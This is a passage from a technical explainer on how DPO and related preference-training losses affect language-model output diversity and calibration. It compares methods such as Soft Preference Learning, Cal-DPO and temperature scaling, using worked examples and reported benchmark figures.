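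Their remedy changes pretraining and SFT rather than the preference loss. They pretrain on documents with short annotations describing their topic and content, then exclude the annotations from the SFT loss. The model first samples an annotation, keeping most of the variety it learned in pretraining, and then writes a response to match it. For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity.

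Entropy gives a less simple picture. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task from three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of choices for the next token, and the total entropy of a complete response, including its length. These are the story results:

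| Model | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, tuned | Total entropy, base | Total entropy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0 | 2.1 | 445 | 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.7 | 2.2 | 692 | 892 |

Tuning reduced the number of choices per token in every model, but the tuned Gemma model's total entropy rose by 29% because its responses were longer and so involved more choices in total. On mathematics and coding, total entropy fell for all three models.

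Cheng and colleagues regressed semantic diversity on entropy per token, controlling for task, prompt, model family and length. A rise of one standard deviation in entropy increased the log-odds of the semantic distance by 0.69 in base models and 2.01 in tuned ones. A distance of 0.2 would therefore rise to 0.33 in a base model and 0.65 in a tuned one. They conclude that tuned models convert uncertainty about tokens into differences in meaning more efficiently than base models do.

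Tuned models still had lower semantic diversity than base models at average entropy and the same length. Their steeper slope may come partly from their lower entropy. If diversity rises quickly at low entropy and levels off at high entropy, tuned models would show a steeper slope even if both kinds of model followed the same curve. The result held in several alternative regressions, but the study is descriptive, and it covers instruction tuning as a whole rather than DPO.

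### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

Soft Preference Learning, the remedy of Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty into its two parts and gives each its own coefficient. The policy maximises

average reward + α × H(π) + β × Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

Setting α = β gives the ordinary RLHF objective. Writing out the entropy and dividing by α turns the objective into

Σ π(y) × [ ( r(y) + β log π_ref(y) ) / α − log π(y) ]

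The fraction is the logarithm of π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α). By the same argument as for DPO, the sum is largest when the policy is proportional to this product:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp( r(y) / α ) / Z

Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss on preference pairs:

−log σ( α [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] − β [log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)] )

This is Cho's two-coefficient loss in different notation, so the preference odds have the exponent 1/α and β controls only the influence of the reference model.

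Suppose 80% of raters prefer response a to response b, but the reference model gives a only 10% of the probability and b the other 90%. The table shows a's probability at the optimum.

| α | β | Share of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 99.999% |
| 1 | 1 (ordinary DPO) | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 76% |

Doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 changes little, but raising α alone to 1 almost reproduces the raters' 80 to 20 split. When both coefficients are raised, the reference model influences the result more than the raters' preferences do.

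The H-DPO loss, from *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), has the same form as the Soft Preference Learning loss but multiplies the policy's log-probability gap by αβ instead of α. Its optimum is proportional to π_ref^(1/α) × exp(r/(αβ)), so H-DPO's α equals the ratio α/β in Soft Preference Learning. Unlike Soft Preference Learning, H-DPO is meant to lower entropy and sharpen the distribution, so its recommended α is below 1. With β = 0.1, lowering α from 1 to 0.8 raises the exponent on the preference odds from 10 to 12.5. The same form of loss can therefore make a model more or less diverse, depending on whether the policy's gap or the reference model's gap has the larger coefficient.

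Separate coefficients also change each pair's starting loss, which is always 0.69 in DPO. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly by 20 nats starts with a loss of 2.13, and one it ranks correctly by 20 nats starts with 0.13. Early training therefore focuses on reducing the reference model's errors, and pairs it already ranks correctly have little effect.

### Comparison with a higher temperature

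The optimum of Soft Preference Learning is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/α and normalized, so α/β acts as a temperature. Slocum and colleagues call it global because it acts on complete responses, unlike the usual sampling temperature, which acts on one token at a time.

Raising the sampling temperature requires no training, but it flattens the probability distribution for every token, including those with only one sensible option. Suppose a sensible token has a probability of 99% and 10,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 1% equally. The combined probability of the unsuitable tokens rises to 9% at a temperature of 1.2 and 34% at 1.4. Even at 9% per token, almost no 100-token response would be free of errors.

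Slocum and colleagues argue that a global temperature avoids this problem because it preserves the ranking of complete responses, so the best response stays the most likely. But preserving the ranking does not limit the total probability of bad responses. For one-token responses, global and token-level temperature are identical.

For longer responses, the exact optimum may be worse. In the earlier example with two-token answers, answers beginning with b had a total probability of 40%, split equally between two endings. A sampling temperature of 2 raises this total to 45%, while a global temperature of 2 raises it to 48%. Flattening the distribution over complete responses favours openings that have many similarly likely continuations, as nonsensical openings do.

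In practice, models trained with Soft Preference Learning stayed mostly coherent, even at a global temperature of 11. This may be because the loss only compares labelled responses, which are mostly fluent, and does not directly raise the probability of nonsense. Training also starts from a fluent model and stops early. The method may therefore work well because training does not reach its theoretical target.

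Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and plotted each of three measures of diversity against each of three measures of quality. In all nine plots, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher sampling temperature. Some sampling methods discard unlikely tokens, which limits the damage from a high temperature. Soft Preference Learning beat all of these in six of the nine.

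They also tested whether diversity helps a model solve hard mathematics problems when it gets many attempts. The next table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of 128 solutions was correct.

| Method | GSM8K, hard | MATH, hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 1 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 54.1 | 30.6 |
| DPO, temperature 1.2 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| Soft Preference Learning, global temperature 1.1 | 58.3 | 29.2 |
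| Soft Preference Learning, global temperature 1.2 | 43.1 | 31.9 |

The best global temperature scored higher than the best sampling temperature, by 4.2 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH. Ordinary DPO did better with a single attempt, and on medium problems it still did better at 128 attempts.

Diversity can help when a model gets many attempts at each problem. Suppose one model solves an easy problem in 20% of attempts and a hard one in 0.1%, while a more diverse model manages 10% and 1%. With one attempt, the first model solves 10% of the problems on average and the second 5.5%. With 128 attempts, both almost always solve the easy problem, but the second model averages 86% and the first 56% because the second solves the hard problem far more often.

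Soft Preference Learning's advantage over temperature became less clear when Slocum and colleagues used min-p sampling, which removes tokens much less likely than the most likely one. DPO then did best on the hard GSM8K problems, and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard MATH problems. All these runs used β = 0.1, so they do not show whether DPO with a larger β would have done as well.

The gains also do not come from representing minorities in proportion to their numbers. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal policy still turns an 80% preference into a 99.999% probability when sampled at a global temperature of 1.2. Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to decline before α reached 1, the value proportional representation requires.

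### Choosing pairs for diversity

Developers can also change the preference pairs instead of the loss. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), a 2025 method by Lanchantin and colleagues, samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores their quality. It uses an unusual good response as the chosen response and a common poor one as the rejected response, so training favours rarity as well as quality.

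The closed form suggests that this can overshoot. Suppose 80% of a model's stories are about a doctor and 20% are about a sailor, with no difference in quality. If the selection makes sailor stories 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones, and the chosen and rejected responses are independent, the ratio π_w/π_l is 2.25 times as high for sailor stories as for doctor stories. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a sailor story by 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300, so 99.9% of the stories would be about sailors.

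Stopping training early limits this effect. Sampling a new pool during training also limits it, because sailors stop counting as unusual once they become common. Raising the sampling temperature cannot reverse the model's preferences in this way, since it only makes the probabilities of its choices more even.

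## Effects on calibration

A language model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Preference-trained models are often overconfident. The exponent 1/β in the DPO optimum is a plausible cause, because it turns a moderate preference into near-certainty. But DPO's measured effects on calibration are mixed, and some researchers have used it to train models to state their uncertainty.

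### Four meanings of calibration

Papers on preference training use the word "calibration" for four different comparisons.

| Quantity | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Probability the model gives an answer | How often such answers are correct |
| Frequency of a response among samples | Share of people who prefer it |
| Implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref) | True reward |
| Confidence the model states in its text | How often such statements are correct |

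A model can do well on one measure of calibration and badly on another. For example, a model whose samples match the raters' preferences exactly also repeats their mistakes, and a model whose answer probabilities are accurate may still write "I am 95% sure" in every response.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

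Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It answers 60 with an average confidence of 95% and gets 48 (80%) right, and it answers the other 40 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 22 (55%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

On a multiple-choice test, a model's confidence is normally the probability of its most likely answer letter, after rescaling the probabilities of the available letters to sum to one. Classwise ECE also measures the calibration of the other letters' probabilities.

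A low ECE does not make a model useful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that assigns 25% to every option on a four-option test is perfectly calibrated but only guesses. ECE can also fall without any change in confidence. A model that is always 100% sure has an ECE equal to its error rate, so raising its accuracy from 80% to 90% halves its ECE.

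Two other measures help separate these effects. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged because it measures ranking, not calibration.

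### What a 70% preference becomes at the optimum

Suppose a question has two one-token answers, a and b, that are equally likely under the reference model. If 70% of raters prefer a, the preference odds are 2.33 and their logarithm is 0.85. The DPO optimum divides this log-odds by β. At β = 0.5 it becomes 1.69, a probability of 84.5% for a. At β = 0.1 it becomes 8.47, a probability of 99.98%.

Sampling at a temperature of 1/β undoes this exactly. At β = 0.5, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds and returns the probability of a to 70%. But this works only because the reference model is uniform, as the next table shows for the same 70% preference.

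| Share of a under the reference model | DPO optimum, β = 0.5 | After a temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.5% | 70.0% |
| 80% | 95.6% | 82.4% |
| 20% | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 37.7% | 43.8% |

The temperature weakens the reference model's influence but does not remove it. Getting back to 70% would take a temperature of 3.6 in the second row and 0.36 in the third, so no single temperature works for both. In the last row no temperature would work, because temperature never changes which answer is more likely. Recovering the raters' odds exactly requires the reference model's odds. Dividing the policy's odds by the reference model's odds and raising the result to the power β gives the raters' odds in every row.

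Even an exact repair recovers only the raters' preferences, which may not match the truth. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the same answer on each of many factual questions, and that answer is correct 90% of the time, because a majority is often more reliable than one person. The DPO model's 84.5% is then closer to 90% than the repaired 70% is. If the questions are about common misconceptions and the majority is right only 40% of the time, both figures are too high, and DPO's is further off.

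### The scale of the implicit reward

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, use "calibrated" in another sense. They call the implicit reward scale-calibrated if log(π/π_ref) equals r/β for every response in the data, where r is the true reward. Preference data do not contain true rewards, so they assign 1/2 to every chosen response and −1/2 to every rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(Δ) + ( log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − 1/(2β) )² + ( log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] + 1/(2β) )²

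Cal-DPO adds squared terms to prevent likelihood displacement, in which chosen responses become less likely during training. At β = 0.1, these terms push the chosen response's log-ratio towards 5 and the rejected one's towards −5. Reaching the first target would make the chosen response about 148 times as likely as under the reference model. In the Cal-DPO paper's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of the chosen responses fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO. However, Cal-DPO scored below DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison.

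The definition is stricter than the theory requires. At the RLHF optimum, log(π/π_ref) equals r/β minus log Z, so the definition holds only if the rewards are shifted so that Z is 1. Fixed rewards of 1/2 and −1/2 do not generally make Z equal 1, and they also give the same gap in quality to a serious error and a minor difference in style.

Cal-DPO does not make output frequencies match the raters' preferences either. With β at 0.1, a reference model that gives a and b equal probability, and 70% of the labels favouring a, the loss is lowest when a gets 97.6% of the pair's combined probability, which is only slightly less extreme than DPO's 99.98%. The *Cal-DPO* paper distinguishes its goal from matching confidence to correctness.

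### Does DPO make models overconfident?

Xiao and colleagues trace the first observation of the problem to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which found that the model's calibration worsened after RLHF. OpenAI did not test DPO, so the finding is only weak evidence about DPO's effect on calibration.

Researchers found clear overconfidence in a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B from the Tulu project. They attribute this to preference collapse spreading from the training pairs to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one letter whether or not it is right. The closed-form solution cannot confirm this explanation because it describes only the prompts in the preference data, and chat preferences rarely involve choosing among the letters A to D.

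Slocum and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral SFT model on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1 and measured calibration on MMLU (a broad knowledge test) and TruthfulQA. The DPO version was clearly less calibrated than the SFT model. Models trained with Soft Preference Learning, which weights entropy separately, soon became better calibrated than the SFT model as the global temperature rose above 1, with about the same accuracy as DPO. When answers are a single letter, applying an ordinary temperature to the DPO model would probably give much of this benefit.

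*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), the most detailed comparison, trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately with SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to each prompt. All three methods used data from the same seven tasks. On the four classification tasks, the paper took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the labels. On the other three, it asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

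| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper's abstract states that both methods made confidence less reliable. Because the starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning and was very overconfident, the experiment shows that DPO failed to correct overconfidence, not that DPO caused it.

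Most of DPO's improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy. On each classification task, the DPO model's average confidence was 1.000 in nine of the ten bins, so its ECE was close to its error rate. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 89.4% and ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.100. On the tenth of HellaSwag answers where it was least confident, the DPO model was 94% confident and 52% accurate. The SFT model was 51% confident and 57% accurate on its own least confident tenth.

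DPO can produce this overconfidence even when every chosen response is true. Suppose the model cannot tell a group of yes-or-no questions apart, and "Yes" is correct for 70% of them. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%. DPO treats the same data as a 70% preference for "Yes" over "No". With a uniform reference model and β = 0.05, the value Xie and colleagues used, the optimal odds of "Yes" are 2.33 (70/30) raised to the power 20 (1/β), or about 23 million to one.

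On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, the DPO model's confidence in its own answers was 0.000 in the four lowest bins, where 14 to 27% of answers were correct, and 1.000 in the five highest, where 62 to 90% were correct. The model was therefore underconfident about its weaker answers and overconfident about its better ones. Its confidence switched from low to high near 50% accuracy, as it would if the odds were raised to a high power. Before training, the model was already 98% confident in a bin with 34% accuracy. GRPO moved the switch to about the same place, so the pattern is not unique to DPO.

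AUROC on the mathematics problems fell from 0.773 to 0.629, and the DPO data may have made the drop larger. For the mathematics and trivia answers, every rejected response was an empty string, which contains no information about plausible mistakes.

Extreme confidence makes it harder to use a model's confidence to decide when it should look something up. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence on a TriviaQA question fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to only 31% for the starting model, but from 2% to 84% for the SFT model. A developer could therefore use the threshold to control how often the SFT model did lookups. Doing them for 58% of questions gave it 95% of the accuracy gain from doing them for every question.

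DPO also had a lower ECE than SFT in *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026), which used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. ECE was 0.112 for SFT, 0.101 for DPO, 0.102 for IPO, 0.106 for SimPO and 0.108 for ORPO. The paper's own method, which breaks each response into a graph of claims and gives less weight to pairs whose graphs are uncertain, reached 0.087. The confidences came from a verifier that checked the claims and from a judge, not from the model's own answer probabilities. The figures therefore do not measure how sure the trained models were, and they are hard to compare with those from the other studies.

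### Temperature scaling and its limits

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to repair calibration. A developer takes questions with known answers, finds the temperature that makes the model's probabilities best fit those answers, and divides all logits by that temperature. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

A temperature fitted to one kind of question may not suit another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four preference-trained models on a mixture of multiple-choice benchmarks. The methods could use questions from the same mixture in one setting and used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, in the other. The table gives ECE, with the uncorrected figures from the Alpaca setting. CALM is the paper's own method.

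| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, same mixture | Temperature, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B (DPO) | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| OLMo 2 7B (DPO) | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B (DPO) | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |
| Vicuna 7B (RLHF) | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |

Temperature scaling worked well on all four models when the temperature was fitted on matching questions, but fitting it on Alpaca made calibration worse for two of them. Alpaca is a demanding test because it mostly calls for free-form text, and a temperature that suits ordinary words may not suit single letters.

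### Borrowing confidence from the pretrained model

Temperature scaling usually needs labelled questions, but the probabilities of a well-calibrated pretrained model can replace the labels. A 2025 method called DACA sets the temperature to bring the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the pretrained model's, using only questions that both models answer the same way. When their answers differ, the post-trained model may have learned something new, and matching the pretrained model's low confidence in the new answer would make it underconfident.

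Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, try to use the disagreements as well. Their method, Dual-Align, extracts a prediction at each layer of the pretrained and post-trained models and finds the layer where the two start to diverge most sharply. It then measures how evenly the support for the final answer is spread over the remaining layers. This measure tends to be unusually low in overconfident models, so Dual-Align chooses a temperature that brings the post-trained model's value closer to the pretrained model's. It gives this second target more weight on questions where the two models diverge more. The table gives ECE on MMLU for the instruction-tuned versions of three models.

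| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align calibrates almost as well as using labels does, and equally well on Gemma. Since all three methods adjust only one number, most of the miscalibration on a single benchmark seems to come from distributions that are too sharp overall. A power transform would produce this effect, although these models went through several kinds of training. Luo and colleagues also applied Dual-Align to versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained with DPO and with two reinforcement learning methods, and it beat DACA on all of them.

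The method needs the pretrained model, and it assumes this model is well calibrated on the questions at hand. Xiao and colleagues chose a different approach partly because developers often have only the final model.

### Retraining for calibration

Calibration-aware fine-tuning continues training the preference-trained model on questions and answers from the relevant domain. The basic version uses SFT on the letter of the correct answer, and optionally on the question text. A second version, for longer training, sorts the questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and adds a penalty that pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy. Xiao and colleagues, who developed the method, report that it reduced ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065 across several models.

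The justification for the penalty is a theory of two regimes, separated by the accuracy of the most accurate model with zero ECE. Below this threshold, a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy, while above it some calibration error is unavoidable. The unavoidable error follows from the definition, but no model can exceed the threshold if models can represent any distribution, as two of the theorems assume. Any model could keep its choice of answers and report its overall accuracy as its confidence in each, which gives an ECE of zero. The observed trade-off must therefore come from the limits of real networks and training, not from an inherent conflict between accuracy and calibration.

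The size of the improvement is also uncertain. When Jin and colleagues used calibration-aware fine-tuning as a baseline, its ECE was about 0.24 on all four models, even with training questions from the same mixture. The two papers share four authors, so Jin and colleagues are unlikely to have misunderstood the method. Differences in data and tuning may explain the gap, but such sensitivity would make the method hard to rely on.

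The proposed alternative, CALM, uses bilevel training, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem fits the model to correct answers after scaling and shifting each token's logit. The outer problem adjusts those scales and shifts to raise the entropy of predictions on held-out questions, which don't need labels. Higher entropy counteracts overconfidence, but it does not measure calibration, and maximising it alone would make every option equally likely. Only fitting the model to correct answers in the inner problem prevents this.

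With Alpaca as training data, CALM had a lower ECE than the uncorrected model in all four cases, but accuracy on Mistral fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Using the same entropy term as a fixed penalty gave worse results, with an ECE of 0.210 and an accuracy of 44.2%. Results for Llama and Mistral also varied noticeably between random seeds. When training questions came from the test mixture, plain temperature scaling beat CALM on every model, usually by a wide margin.

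Jin and colleagues also tested free-form answers. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the size of each group as the model's confidence in that answer. With training on one trivia dataset and testing on another, the average error was 0.067 for CALM and 0.085 for the uncorrected models. The uncorrected Llama model had an error of only 0.051 on free-form answers, compared with 0.178 on multiple-choice questions. The tasks differ, but a model that looks badly overconfident when choosing a letter may be much less so when answering in its own words.

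### Training models to state their confidence

DPO pairs can also differ only in stated confidence. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions and state a probability of being correct. They then copied each response, replacing the stated number with the probability the model had given its answer token. They used the edited copy as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. The goal was to make stated confidence match the token probability, regardless of whether the answers were right.

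| Model | Average gap before DPO (points) | Average gap after DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 | 44.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 | 48.9 |

The gap shrank only for Gemma, whose confidences of both kinds were mostly above 90% before training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have just reinforced this high confidence. Likelihood displacement might explain why the gap didn't shrink for the other models. The two responses in each pair are identical except for a few digits, so the probability could have moved to a number in neither response.

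Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, based their pairs on correctness instead. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to break its long answers into separate claims, each with a stated confidence between 0 and 1. A verifier checked the claims against search results, and a larger model rewrote the confidences and the reasoning behind them but left the claims unchanged. Supported claims got a confidence above 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the corrected version.

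| Benchmark | Stage | Accuracy of claims (%) | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | Before DPO | 78.1 | 0.605 | 0.157 | 0.200 |
| FactBench | After DPO | 82.5 | 0.648 | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| Biography | Before DPO | 49.2 | 0.618 | 0.438 | 0.446 |
| Biography | After DPO | 64.7 | 0.688 | 0.195 | 0.266 |

On biographies, DPO more than halved the expected calibration error (ECE), a drop of 0.243. If the model had been overconfident throughout, its higher accuracy would explain about 0.155 of that drop, so the stated confidences must have improved too. On FactBench, a set of varied factual prompts, the model got better at telling true claims from false ones, but its ECE did not improve and its Brier score got slightly worse. Later reinforcement learning on factual accuracy lowered the FactBench ECE to 0.136.

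Liu and Wang prefer AUROC because a model can get a low ECE by giving every claim the same average confidence. This is a good reason when the aim is to filter out doubtful claims, but a user who reads "80%" also needs about 80% of such claims to be correct. The choice of measure also affects how methods compare. When they trained the confidences with GRPO and a reward based on the Brier score, the FactBench ECE was 0.136, better than DPO's, but AUROC was only 0.602. When they rewarded accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9.

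These results show that DPO need not make a model overconfident. When the model states its confidence in text, the power 1/β sharpens its choice of which number to write, and that number can be low. But the corrections have to contain the right numbers. Suppose 70% of a group of claims are true, the model cannot tell which, and it has been writing 0.9 and 0 equally often. Correcting its mistakes creates a 70% preference for 0.9 over 0, and at β = 0.1 the optimum writes 0.9 about 4,800 times as often as 0. The ideal answer, 0.7, appears in none of the pairs, but corrections based on the accuracy of the whole group would supply it.
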